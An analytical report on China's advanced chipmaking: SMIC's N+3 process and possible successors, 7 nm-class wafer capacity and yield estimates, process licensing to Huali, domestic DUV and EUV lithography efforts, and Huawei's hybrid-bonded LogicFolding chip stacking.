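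TechInsights was more pessimistic about yield. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC had pushed the metal pitch so far with DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. This was an informed expectation, since a teardown can't measure yield when every chip in a phone is one that worked. The same article inferred from Krishnamurthy's wording that the gate pitch had barely changed since N+2, but the pitch had shrunk by 9.5%.

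### How much of the gap is the process?

Huawei's processor matches N6 on density but is not competitive with current processors. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, according to Ahmad and Wagner, who combined several testers' benchmarks. The gap in efficiency is wider. Huawei's fastest core draws about 4.5 W. One of Apple's efficiency cores, the small ones that handle a phone's lighter work, is 20% faster on integer calculations and draws 1 W, so it does about 5.4 times as much integer work per joule (1.2 × 4.5).

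The manufacturing process accounts for part of that, and the core's design accounts for the rest. A better process lets transistors reach the same clock speed at a lower voltage, which saves energy. A better design does more work per clock cycle.

Apple's M1, a chip from 2020, is a fairer comparison because its fast core draws about the same 4.5 W as Huawei's. Apple's core is 57% faster, doing 35% more work per clock cycle at a clock speed about 16% higher (1.57 / 1.35 = 1.16). Most of the clock difference probably comes from the manufacturing process. The difference in work per cycle comes mainly from design, though TSMC's 5 nm process also helped by giving Apple more transistors for a wider core. Huawei's core does about as much work per cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design, which Ahmad and Wagner consider a real achievement for a company cut off from the best factories. They also found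 only compact two-fin cells in the Kirin. TSMC's N6 customers can use larger three-fin cells where speed matters most, so the lack of that choice in SMIC's process may also hold back Huawei's fast core.

The gains from the Kirin 9020 to the 9030 Pro are easier to divide between manufacturing and design. The smaller gate pitch and cell height should shrink a block of logic by about 18%. Huawei's middle-sized cores shrank by about 22%, so a tighter layout probably accounts for the rest. These cores also do 17% more integer work per clock cycle, and the smallest cores do 14% more. Those gains come from design, because smaller transistors do not by themselves change how much a core does in a cycle. The smallest cores do 45% more integer work per joule, but the middle-sized cores do 7% less. Neither type could sustain its rated top speed in the tests, which suggests that heat, power or stability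 limited them.

The graphics processor improved most, by 70 to 79% in two benchmarks. Huawei raised its clock speed by 11% and gave it six compute units instead of four, which together account for nearly all of the gain (1.11 × 1.5 = 1.67). The current flagship chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

### N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not announced either of the next two steps. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what these steps could look like from the room N+3 leaves for improvement and from techniques other chipmakers have already used.

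For N+4, SMIC would start by shortening the cells from N+3's 228 nm to 198 nm, partly by going back from five M0 lines between the power lines to four. To fit the transistors into the shorter cells, it would also have to halve the isolating gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on N3. The gate pitch could shrink from 57 to 54 nm. Together these changes would multiply the density by 228/198 × 57/54, or about 1.22, to 137.8 MTr/mm², roughly that of TSMC's N5 in 2020.

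The shorter cell leaves less room for M2, the metal layer that connects cells with each other. About 5.7 M2 lines cross each cell. To fit as many in a 198 nm cell, SMIC would have to reduce the M2 pitch from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. SMIC now fits three M1 lines to every two gates, which at a 54 nm gate pitch requires an M1 pitch of 36 nm and probably quadruple patterning too. SMIC could avoid this by using one M1 line per gate, at a relaxed 54 nm pitch, but designers would have less room to route signals. N+3 seems to need quadruple patterning for its fins and M0, while N+4 would need it for three or four layers, each with its own cuts to align.

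None of these changes is unusual. Intel reached a 54 nm gate pitch without EUV, though on its troubled 10 nm generation. The difficulty adds up because each change reduces the tolerance for errors in the others. A small overlay error that is harmless on N+3 can ruin a connection on N+4, where the lines on both levels are closer together. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did.

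Some of the work is already visible in patents. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes an application that SMIC first filed in October 2024. It combines quadruple patterning with the simpler method of printing and etching twice, which gives up some density but ties designers less to regular rows of lines. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, also by chentfred, reports that SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, has published its own DUV route to 5 nm. Patents show that a company has considered a method, but they are weak evidence that it works on thousands of wafers a month.

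N+5 would need a bigger change. Ahmad and Wagner project that SMIC would move the power wiring and some of the transistors' contacts to the back of the chip. That would free space on the front, so the cell could shrink to 170 nm while M0 relaxed to about 34 nm. The gate pitch would shrink only from 54 to 53 nm, since even companies with EUV have found about 48 nm to be the practical limit. The density would reach 163.6 MTr/mm², about 11% less than the 184 that Intel's densest 18A cells reach today.

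To build N+5, SMIC would have to thin the finished wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, line up new patterns with structures on the other side and add a second set of metal layers. It would also still need most of N+4's multi-patterning, because moving the power lines relieves crowding in the wiring but leaves the fins and gates as hard to print as before. Ahmad and Wagner therefore doubt that N+5 could compete on cost even if it works.

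There is no sign of N+4 in a product yet. Huawei did not name the process when it launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*. UDN's *華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」…分析機構稱是工程挑戰* reported a leaker's teardown, according to which the chip's computing layer is made on N+3 and a second layer, for memory, on the older N+2.

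## How many advanced chips can China make, and can it build the missing machines?

SMIC does not publish how many 7 nm-class wafers it makes. Its quarterly results give only totals that combine phone processors with cheap power chips. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, up 33.9% from a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍* puts that capacity at 1.116 million wafers a month. SMIC counts in 200 mm wafers, but advanced factories use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so its capacity equals about 496,000 of the larger wafers a month.

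Most of that capacity goes to older chips. In UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*, Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, points out that the great majority of SMIC's output is still 28 nm or older and that its share of the world foundry market has stayed around 5.5% for years. As a Taiwanese official, Tung has reasons to play SMIC down, but SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gives a similar account of its third quarter in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He attributes the unexpected growth to power, specialty memory and controller chips, which support an AI processor but don't do its calculations.

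### How many 7 nm-class wafers?

Estimates of China's advanced chip output at the turn of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month. The low figure comes from a February 2026 Nikkei Asia report, republished by KrASIA as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. It cites two unnamed people, one of whom also mentioned a goal of another 500,000 wafers by 2030. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) links the planned expansion to SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers.

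The higher figures are for SMIC alone. SemiAnalysis modelled SMIC's capacity in September 2025 and called its result conservative. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) heard from industry sources that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The bank UBS heard of a much larger national target in industry discussions, according to Improve the News. Hua Hong's sister company Huali is a newcomer, and a March 2026 Reuters report in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, describes its plans.

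| Source | Covers | 7 nm-class wafers a month | Later plans or forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KrASIA | all of China | under 20,000 in early 2026 | target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| CSIS, via Wccftech | SMIC | target of 50,000 for the end of 2025 | none given |
| UBS, via Improve the News | all of China | none given | target of 150,000–160,000 for the end of 2027 |
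| Dawn | Huali | test production in March 2026 | a few thousand by the end of 2026 |

Part of the gap may arise because SemiAnalysis estimates what the machines could process, while Nikkei's figure is for output. A new line can take a long time to reach its planned volume. But idle machines can't explain much of the gap, because SMIC's factories have been nearly full all year.

SMIC's own totals provide a check on the growth forecasts. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity during 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. SMIC's total capacity was 1.078 million wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to the chip-industry website AnySilicon. It grew by 38,000 over the next two quarters, equivalent to about 17,000 wafers of 300 mm across all processes. SMIC therefore seems to have added far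 too little to double a base of 45,000 within the year, unless it converted older lines, but it could just about double a base of 20,000. A fair range for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2026 is 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or roughly 6 to 12% of its total.

Huawei-linked plants could change that picture, but outsiders can't yet measure their output. The same Financial Times report described a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips that was due to start by the end of 2025, with two more to follow in 2026. Together they could produce more than SMIC's similar lines did at the time. It was unclear who owned the plants, and Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans to have its own. SemiAnalysis treats such plants as Huawei's and, according to The Decoder, thinks they could match or overtake SMIC in 2026. They are better left out of the total until someone finds a chip made in one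 of them, or at least a wafer count.

Demand already exceeds what SMIC can make. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that this shortage is a more immediate obstacle to China's attempt to replace Nvidia than any lack of design skill. Huawei is SMIC's largest 7 nm customer, and its phone processors compete with its Ascend AI chips for the same lines. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are all increasing production of their own AI chips. Zhao expects a severe industry-wide shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028. Epoch AI disagrees with Liang and Li about Huawei, which it expects to run short of high-bandwidth memory before logic wafers.

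### How many of the chips work?

A wafer count means little without the yield, and for AI chips the yield depends heavily on size. Suppose flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and any flaw ruins the chip it hits. A chip of area A then catches A × D flaws on average. Divide the chip into n tiny squares, each of which escapes with a probability of 1 − AD/n. The chip works only if every square escapes, which has a probability of (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches:

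Y = exp(−A × D)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, combines two logic dies of about 665 mm² (6.65 cm²) each. With an illustrative D of 0.2 flaws per cm², the yield would be exp(−1.33), or about 26%. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and their yield at the same D would be exp(−0.8), or about 45%.

The smaller die also wastes less space at the wafer's round edge. About 80 of the larger dies fit on a wafer and 21 would work, enough for ten 910Cs. About 143 of the smaller ones fit and 64 would work, enough for 32 Ascend 950s. Each 950 contains less silicon, so the area of working silicon is a fairer comparison than the number of chips. One wafer gives about 14,000 mm² of working silicon with the larger dies and 25,700 mm² with the smaller ones, 1.8 times as much. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to improve yield, because TSMC had made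 many of the 910C's dies and SMIC would have to make most of the 950's.

The value of D is uncertain. According to Wccftech, CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 20% for fully functional chips. According to TechPowerUp, the Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield of Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% within a year and that Huawei and SMIC were aiming for 60%. Epoch AI assumed that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. If the 20% and 40% figures describe the 665 mm² die, each implies a value of D, which can be used to calculate a yield for the 137 mm² die.

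| Basis | D (flaws per cm²) | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, 40% | 0.14 | 40% | 58% |
| Illustration | 0.20 | 26% | 45% |
| CSIS, 20% | 0.24 | 20% | 38% |
| Epoch AI's phone-chip assumption | 0.26 | 18% | 35% |

The 20% and 40% figures might both be right. An AI chip contains many identical cores, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip in a lower grade, but CSIS counted only flawless chips. Both figures come from unnamed people and describe SMIC's older N+2 process. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, which needs more quadruple patterning, and nobody has reported its yield. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real flaws tend to cluster, and several flaws on one chip ruin only that chip.

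The yields are also a reason to doubt the highest capacity figures. Wccftech calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascends in all of 2025, many of them with TSMC dies. SMIC was evidently using most of its advanced wafers for other products, such as phones, or had fewer than the estimates suggest.

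### SMIC's process spreads to other factories

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali, the Shanghai foundry in the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction. A company does not normally give a competitor its best process, especially when customers are queuing for it. Huali gets the results of years of trial and error, including which films to deposit, how long to etch them and how to keep dozens of masks aligned.

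Huali began its own 7 nm research in 2025 at Hua Hong's Fab 6, with help from Chinese equipment suppliers including SiCarrier, according to Dawn. Feng (2026), in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*, reports that the listed company, Hua Hong, completed its purchase of Huali in the third quarter. TrendForce describes that deal as a purchase of Fab 5, so the 7 nm line at Fab 6 may still be outside the listed company.

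The licence matters for the sanctions because suppliers often have to rely on what a buyer tells them about its factory. CSIS reported that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would use etching, deposition and inspection machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They then legally bought the machines, which were of the kinds SMIC needed and were not restricted for China as a whole. CSIS's sources linked these purchases to SMIC's plan for 50,000 wafers a month.

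Once several companies have the process, a factory that has bought machines for older chips can use them to make 7 nm chips. Refusing to sell SMIC a new machine then achieves less, because another factory may already own one. Ahmad and Wagner also expect chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head to benefit. The MATCH Act, the bill before the US Congress, would address part of this problem by naming Hua Hong along with SMIC, Huawei and the two big memory makers, according to Tom's Hardware. For now the licence adds only a few thousand wafers a month to national output, perhaps a tenth of what SMIC makes.

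### Etching and deposition machines

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, the steps that multi-patterning repeats most. The best evidence of progress comes from YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before American restrictions in 2022, and it is now moving toward factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

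Flash memory is a favourable case, however, because YMTC gains density by stacking many layers of memory cells, which takes deep etching and a lot of deposition but no especially fine printing. Logic at 7 nm tolerates less error, because a spacer film that is a nanometre too thick moves every line patterned from it. Huali's test line, which has SiCarrier among its suppliers, is the more relevant trial for logic, but its yield is not public.

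Chinese industry leaders don't claim to have solved the problem. In 2026, thirteen executives proposed a five-year plan that calls for building and testing 7 nm lines with entirely Chinese equipment, along with stable production at 14 nm, TrendForce reported. Setting this as a goal for 2030 suggests that no such 7 nm line is running yet. The toolmakers are also divided into two camps, one around Huawei and the other made up of traditional equipment companies, that compete for money and influence, according to an essay in American Affairs.

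Chinese toolmakers won't lack customers. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to almost $61 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce. Chinese chipmakers that can't be sure of getting foreign spare parts also have a reason to buy domestic machines.

### DUV lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July, and Reuters identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, which carries the Reuters report, reports that Aishengna took in teams from two older efforts, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate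 of SiCarrier. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, and chipmakers were testing them on 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

Twenty machines is a small number for "mass production." ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Twenty would add about 6% to the 340 or so that Chinese factories are thought to have already.

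The quality of these machines matters more than their number. A 28 nm-class immersion machine could print the same coarse lines as the machines SMIC uses for N+3, but making 7 nm chips also requires precise alignment between layers, called overlay, at a commercially viable speed. Aishengna has published no overlay figure. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

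China's record in building lithography machines gives grounds for caution. The government backed SMEE from 2002 to build DUV machines, and in 2011 the company had a prototype for 90 nm chips, which has barely sold since. In December 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders announced a 28 nm machine online and quickly deleted the post. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in June 2026, recounts this history and concludes that SMEE still struggles to deliver even 90 nm machines in quantity. SMEE disputes that. In November it said its dry DUV machines had processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers and were available over 92% of the time, according to Global Times. It did not name the chipmakers. Dry machines, which have no water under the lens, are used only for a chip's coarser layers.

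AI Futures Project estimated when China might have a machine that can make 7 nm chips by comparing China's progress with ASML's. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, eight years later, and TSMC started making 7 nm chips with immersion machines three years after that. Adding 8 and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, which counts from the start of each industry's DUV work, gives 2032 to 2038.

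UBS sounds more optimistic, but its forecast is easier to meet. It expects China to produce immersion machines in volume within two to five years of September 2026, but doesn't require that they make 7 nm chips commercially. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Between these views, the early 2030s seems a reasonable guess for 7 nm production on Chinese scanners. SMIC's willingness to use them will be better evidence than any announcement. It has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, according to TrendForce. Until now, Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic scanners whenever they could get one from ASML, so Chinese toolmakers have lacked the kind of feedback that ASML gets from TSMC.

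Even with a good scanner, China would still depend on foreign suppliers for light-sensitive film. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the film that DUV machines of this kind need, according to AI Futures Project, and Japan could cut off supplies.

### EUV lithography machines

EUV light hardly occurs naturally on Earth, so an EUV machine has to make its own. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines send it through a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses.

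Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year (summarised by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. Huawei coordinates the project, and the Communist Party's science and technology commission oversees it. The team includes former ASML engineers and took parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them from online auctions. People close to the project said it would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. An institute in Changchun is developing mirrors to replace those of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, but they are still less accurate. China has shown that it can assemble an EUV light source and optics partly from foreign parts, which is still far from manufacturing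 them.

Reuters still described the project as a prototype in July 2026, according to TrendForce. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machines but gave no date (iXBT, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). The same month a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source, said that 90% of its components were Chinese, and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the light source's reported performance fell far short of what a factory needs. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that a Korean maker of inspection equipment could truthfully make a similar claim, but that it would not matter to chip production.

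Some earlier reports of Chinese progress on EUV were false alarms. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed this. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but that is still an academic project. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that lavish state funding encourages frequent announcements and leaves money stuck in projects that don't work technically.

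The builders and the sceptics disagree less than their dates suggest, because a first working chip can come long before a commercially viable machine. Beijing officially aims to make working chips with the prototype in 2028, and people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and the Korean experts doubt that it can build a commercially viable one in that time. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020.

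AI Futures Project bases its forecast on that gap. It treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 and estimates that China will reach commercial 5 nm production in 2037 to 2039. Its other method uses the 23 years between the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm chips. Adding 23 years to 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's effort, gives a range of 2038 to 2044.

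One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It already knows which approach works, so it can skip ASML's work with xenon and start with tin. The state is paying, so suppliers don't need a business case, and AI systems can already help with the millions of lines of software in such a machine. Sceptics have also been wrong recently. In 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that, according to Reuters, the Shenzhen team had already reached.

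But ASML could rely on Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before EUV began, and on TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines and invest in the company. China's suppliers have mostly grown out of universities, and they have barely started on the light-sensitive films that EUV needs. Knowing how ASML succeeded doesn't speed up physical work such as polishing mirrors. The insiders' date of 2030 is plausible for a first chip, but mass production before the mid-2030s would require China to move much faster than ASML did at every later stage.

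Epoch AI also expects no Chinese machine to ease SMIC's constraints before 2030, so the company would have to rely on multi-patterning for the rest of the decade. Huawei is planning for that. When Yu confirmed the EUV work, he also promoted LogicFolding, which does not depend on finer lithography.

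## How does stacking logic work, and how does it differ from shrinking?

Stacking logic, as Huawei does with LogicFolding, suits a chipmaker without EUV machines because the new features it needs are large. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei's first stacked phone chip, the copper pads that join the two layers are 1.5 µm apart, about 46 times the spacing of the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process. He Tingbo, whose team designs Huawei's chips, writes in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) that Huawei made the pads with equipment of the 40 nm generation. The paper calls the Kirin 9050 Pro "Kirin 2026". The hard parts are getting two wafers flat enough, lining them up and deciding which circuits go on which layer.

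### Joining two wafers

The factory makes two complete wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring. A machine turns one over and presses it against the other, so the wiring of both meets in the middle. The joint is called a hybrid bond because it connects insulator to insulator and copper to copper at the same time. *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the tolerances, and *2nd Generation 3D V-Cache Enablement* (Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues, 2024) gives the chemistry.

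1. The factory covers each wafer with an insulator, usually silicon oxide, and sets copper pads into it. The pads on one wafer mirror those on the other.
2. A polisher flattens both surfaces until the height of the insulator varies by no more than about 0.2 nm. It leaves the copper a few nanometres lower.
3. A plasma and a wet clean prepare the surfaces, which end up covered in hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom with a hydrogen atom attached).
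4. A bonding machine aligns the wafers and brings them into contact at room temperature. Weak hydrogen bonds between the hydroxyl groups hold the insulators together, while the copper pads do not touch yet.
5. An oven heats the pair to between 200 and 300 °C. The hydroxyl groups react with each other, releasing water and leaving strong silicon-oxygen bonds. Copper expands more than the oxide around it, so the pads swell into contact and fuse.

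The distance the copper sits below the surface after step 2 has to match its expansion in step 5. A pad 1 µm deep grows by only about 4 nm when it heats up by 250 °C. If the polisher removes too much copper, the pads never meet, and if it removes too little, they push the insulators apart. A dust particle smaller than a micrometre can also hold the surfaces apart over many pads.

Older stacked chips use tiny balls of solder instead of hybrid bonds. The balls need space between them because solder spreads when it melts. Intel's solder bumps are 36 µm apart, compared with less than 10 µm for its hybrid bonds, according to Intel's *Foveros Direct 3D revolutionizes chip integration for AI and HPC* (2025). Halving the spacing quadruples the number of connections that fit in the same area, so a square millimetre has room for about 770 connections at 36 µm, 12,300 at 9 µm and 444,000 at 1.5 µm.

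Huawei uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins whole wafers before cutting them into chips. This needs only one alignment and allows the closest spacing between connections. In a test with the toolmaker EV Group, imec (2026), a Belgian research centre, bonded pads 200 nm apart and kept every chip on a 300 mm wafer within 40 nm of its target. But both wafers must carry chips of the same size, and the machine bonds faulty chips along with good ones. Die-to-wafer bonding avoids both problems by placing tested chips one at a time, at 1,600 to 2,000 an hour.

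Die-to-wafer bonding is more accurate than He Tingbo's figure of about a micrometre. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, describe a commercial machine with a specified error below 200 nm, though two of them work for Besi, which makes it. The French laboratory CEA-Leti has shown die-to-wafer bonding at a pitch of 1 µm. Huawei probably could have reached 1.5 µm by bonding either individual dies or whole wafers, and bonding whole wafers is faster.

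### Getting through the silicon

Bonding two wafers face to face leaves bare silicon on both outer sides, but power and signals have to get in. One layer therefore needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper columns that run from the back of the silicon to the wiring on its front. A new wafer is about 775 µm thick, and a via is usually only 10 to 20 times as deep as it is wide, so the factory has to grind the silicon down until narrow vias can reach through it.

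Semiconductor Digest used that ratio to estimate that an AMD processor die with vias about 2.5 µm wide was 25 to 50 µm thick. Woychik and colleagues show a stack of eight wafers, each thinned to 14 µm, with vias 1.2 µm wide. Huawei's vias are less than 1.5 µm wide, according to He Tingbo's *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), so its thinned silicon is probably no more than about 30 µm thick. Silicon that thin bends easily, and a die that is bowed when a machine places it can stretch as it flattens, moving its pads out of line.

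Vias also take up space that transistors could use. Copper and silicon shrink by different amounts as they cool, which strains the silicon around a via and changes how nearby transistors behave, so designers leave an empty ring, called the keep-out zone, around each via. On the AMD die, 24,000 vias and their keep-out zones cover about 0.8 mm², or 33 µm² each, enough for some 3,000 transistors on a 7 nm-class process. Huawei gives its keep-out zone as less than 1.5 µm and its via pitch as less than 6 µm. If the zone extended 1.5 µm on every side of a 1.5 µm via, each via would occupy a circle 4.5 µm across. At a 6 µm pitch, the vias would then take up 44% of the silicon.

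Face-to-face bonding avoids most of that loss because signals cross directly from one layer's wiring to the other's, without passing through the vias that face-to-back stacking needs. Broadcom, which designs stacked chips for other companies, gets about 1,500 signals per square millimetre face to back and 14,000 face to face, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*.

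The same geometry makes a third layer much harder to add than a second. Once two wafers are face to face, a third has to sit against the back of one of them, and every signal to it has to pass through a via. Huawei's plans for three or more layers therefore depend on making vias much smaller.

### How finely to cut the circuit

Placing bonds closer together lets designers put smaller pieces of a circuit on separate layers. According to DVHardware, AMD expected in 2021 that chip designs would move from stacking whole dies to splitting modules and eventually folding single circuits.

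The coarsest way to divide a chip between two layers is to keep the logic on one and put extra memory on the other. AMD's 3D V-Cache adds 64 MiB of memory to a processor's 32 MiB cache and triples its bandwidth without increasing the delay, according to WikiChip Fuse's *AMD 3D Stacks SRAM Bumplessly*. Cache is easy to move to another layer because it exchanges only addresses and data with the rest of the processor, over a limited number of lines. It also shrinks poorly, so making it on an older process sacrifices little density. In the second generation of V-Cache, AMD put a 7 nm memory die on a 5 nm processor die.

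AMD's MI300 series of AI chips puts compute dies on top of base dies. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes up to eight GPU dies on four dies that handle communication. Both layers contain working logic, but each unit sits entirely on one layer. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes a newer model with eight compute dies made on TSMC's N2 and two base dies made on N3P. The base dies hold the cache, the memory controllers and the network between units. Nvidia does not stack its AI chips this way, even in its coming Rubin generation. Intel does in Clearwater Forest, a server processor with 12 compute dies on three base dies.

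LogicFolding splits the units themselves between layers. A processor's clock speed is limited by its critical path, the slowest chain of gates between two flip-flops, which store bits. Huawei spreads the gates of critical paths across both layers and treats the bond between them as one more level of wiring. Software has to assign every cell to a layer, and for a block with a million cells the number of possible assignments has about 300,000 digits. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentiable Partitioning With Dual-Max 3D Wirelength Model and Hybrid Bonding Terminal Awareness* that each choice affects both the length of the wires and the number of bonds the block needs. Their program starts by giving each cell a probability of being on a particular layer, so that it can adjust all the cells together in small steps.

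The finest-grained form of stacking would put a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, on the same wafer. Lithography could align the layers to within a few nanometres, so the connections between them could be as fine as ordinary wiring. But making transistors usually requires temperatures near 1,000 °C, which would ruin the layer underneath. The best-known project is the complementary FET (CFET), which places the two types of transistor in a logic gate one above the other. Stanford researchers have instead built a prototype with carbon nanotube transistors, but at 90/130 nm dimensions, according to the blog trackr.live's *Two Ways to Go Vertical*. Neither approach has been used in a commercial logic chip.

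| Chip | What is stacked | Bonding pitch | Bonds per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 3D V-Cache, second generation | cache and processor cores | 9 µm | 12,300 | on sale |
| AMD MI300 series | compute dies on base dies | 9 µm | 12,300 | on sale |
| Intel Clearwater Forest | compute dies on base dies | 9 µm | 12,300 | shipping since early 2026 |
| Fujitsu Monaka | processor cores on cache | 9 µm | 12,300 | volume production due in 2027 |
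| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | parts of single blocks | 1.5 µm (Huawei's figure) | 444,000 | on sale since autumn 2026 |

TSMC bonds the AMD chips and supplies the technology for Monaka, which Broadcom helped to design. It has offered a 6 µm pitch since 2025 and plans 4.5 µm for 2029. TSMC (2026) promises 1.8 times as many connections between two A14 dies in 2029 as between two N2 dies, which matches a move from 6 to 4.5 µm ((6/4.5)² = 1.78). Intel (2024) plans 3 µm for the second generation of its own technology. Huawei's pitch is finer than all of these, but its rivals have had less need for fine bonds because they can still buy denser transistors and they divide their designs between layers at points where 9 µm bonds are enough. Broadcom and Fujitsu also avoided putting logic on logic in Monaka, partly because of heat.

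### Where the speed comes from

Folding helps because long wires are slow. A wire of length L has a resistance of r × L and a capacitance of c × L, where r and c are the values per unit of length. Each short piece of the wire has to carry the charge for everything beyond it, and adding up those contributions gives a delay of about:

½ × r × c × L²

A wire twice as long therefore takes four times as long to carry a signal.

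If a square block of circuits with side s is split evenly between two layers, each layer needs an area of s²/2, a square with side 0.71s. If every wire shrinks in proportion, wires become 29% shorter and the delay of an unbuffered wire halves (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Folding the block in half instead shortens the average connection between two random points by only 25%, because it halves distances in one direction and leaves the other unchanged.

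The 29% is an upper limit on the average reduction in wire length. Real designs usually fall below it, because many wires connect neighbouring cells that are just as far apart after folding. An individual long wire can shrink by much more if its two ends end up one above the other. He Tingbo's reported figures are consistent with this, with wires 20% shorter on typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. The limit rises to 42% with three layers and 50% with four.

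Engineers divide a chip's longest wires into segments with repeaters, small circuits that boost the signal, so that the total delay grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. Folding a wire with repeaters saves at most 29% of its delay, compared with up to half for a wire without them. Folding also removes some of the repeaters. Ahmad and Wagner point out that a large share of a modern core's delay and energy goes into driving long wires and their repeaters.

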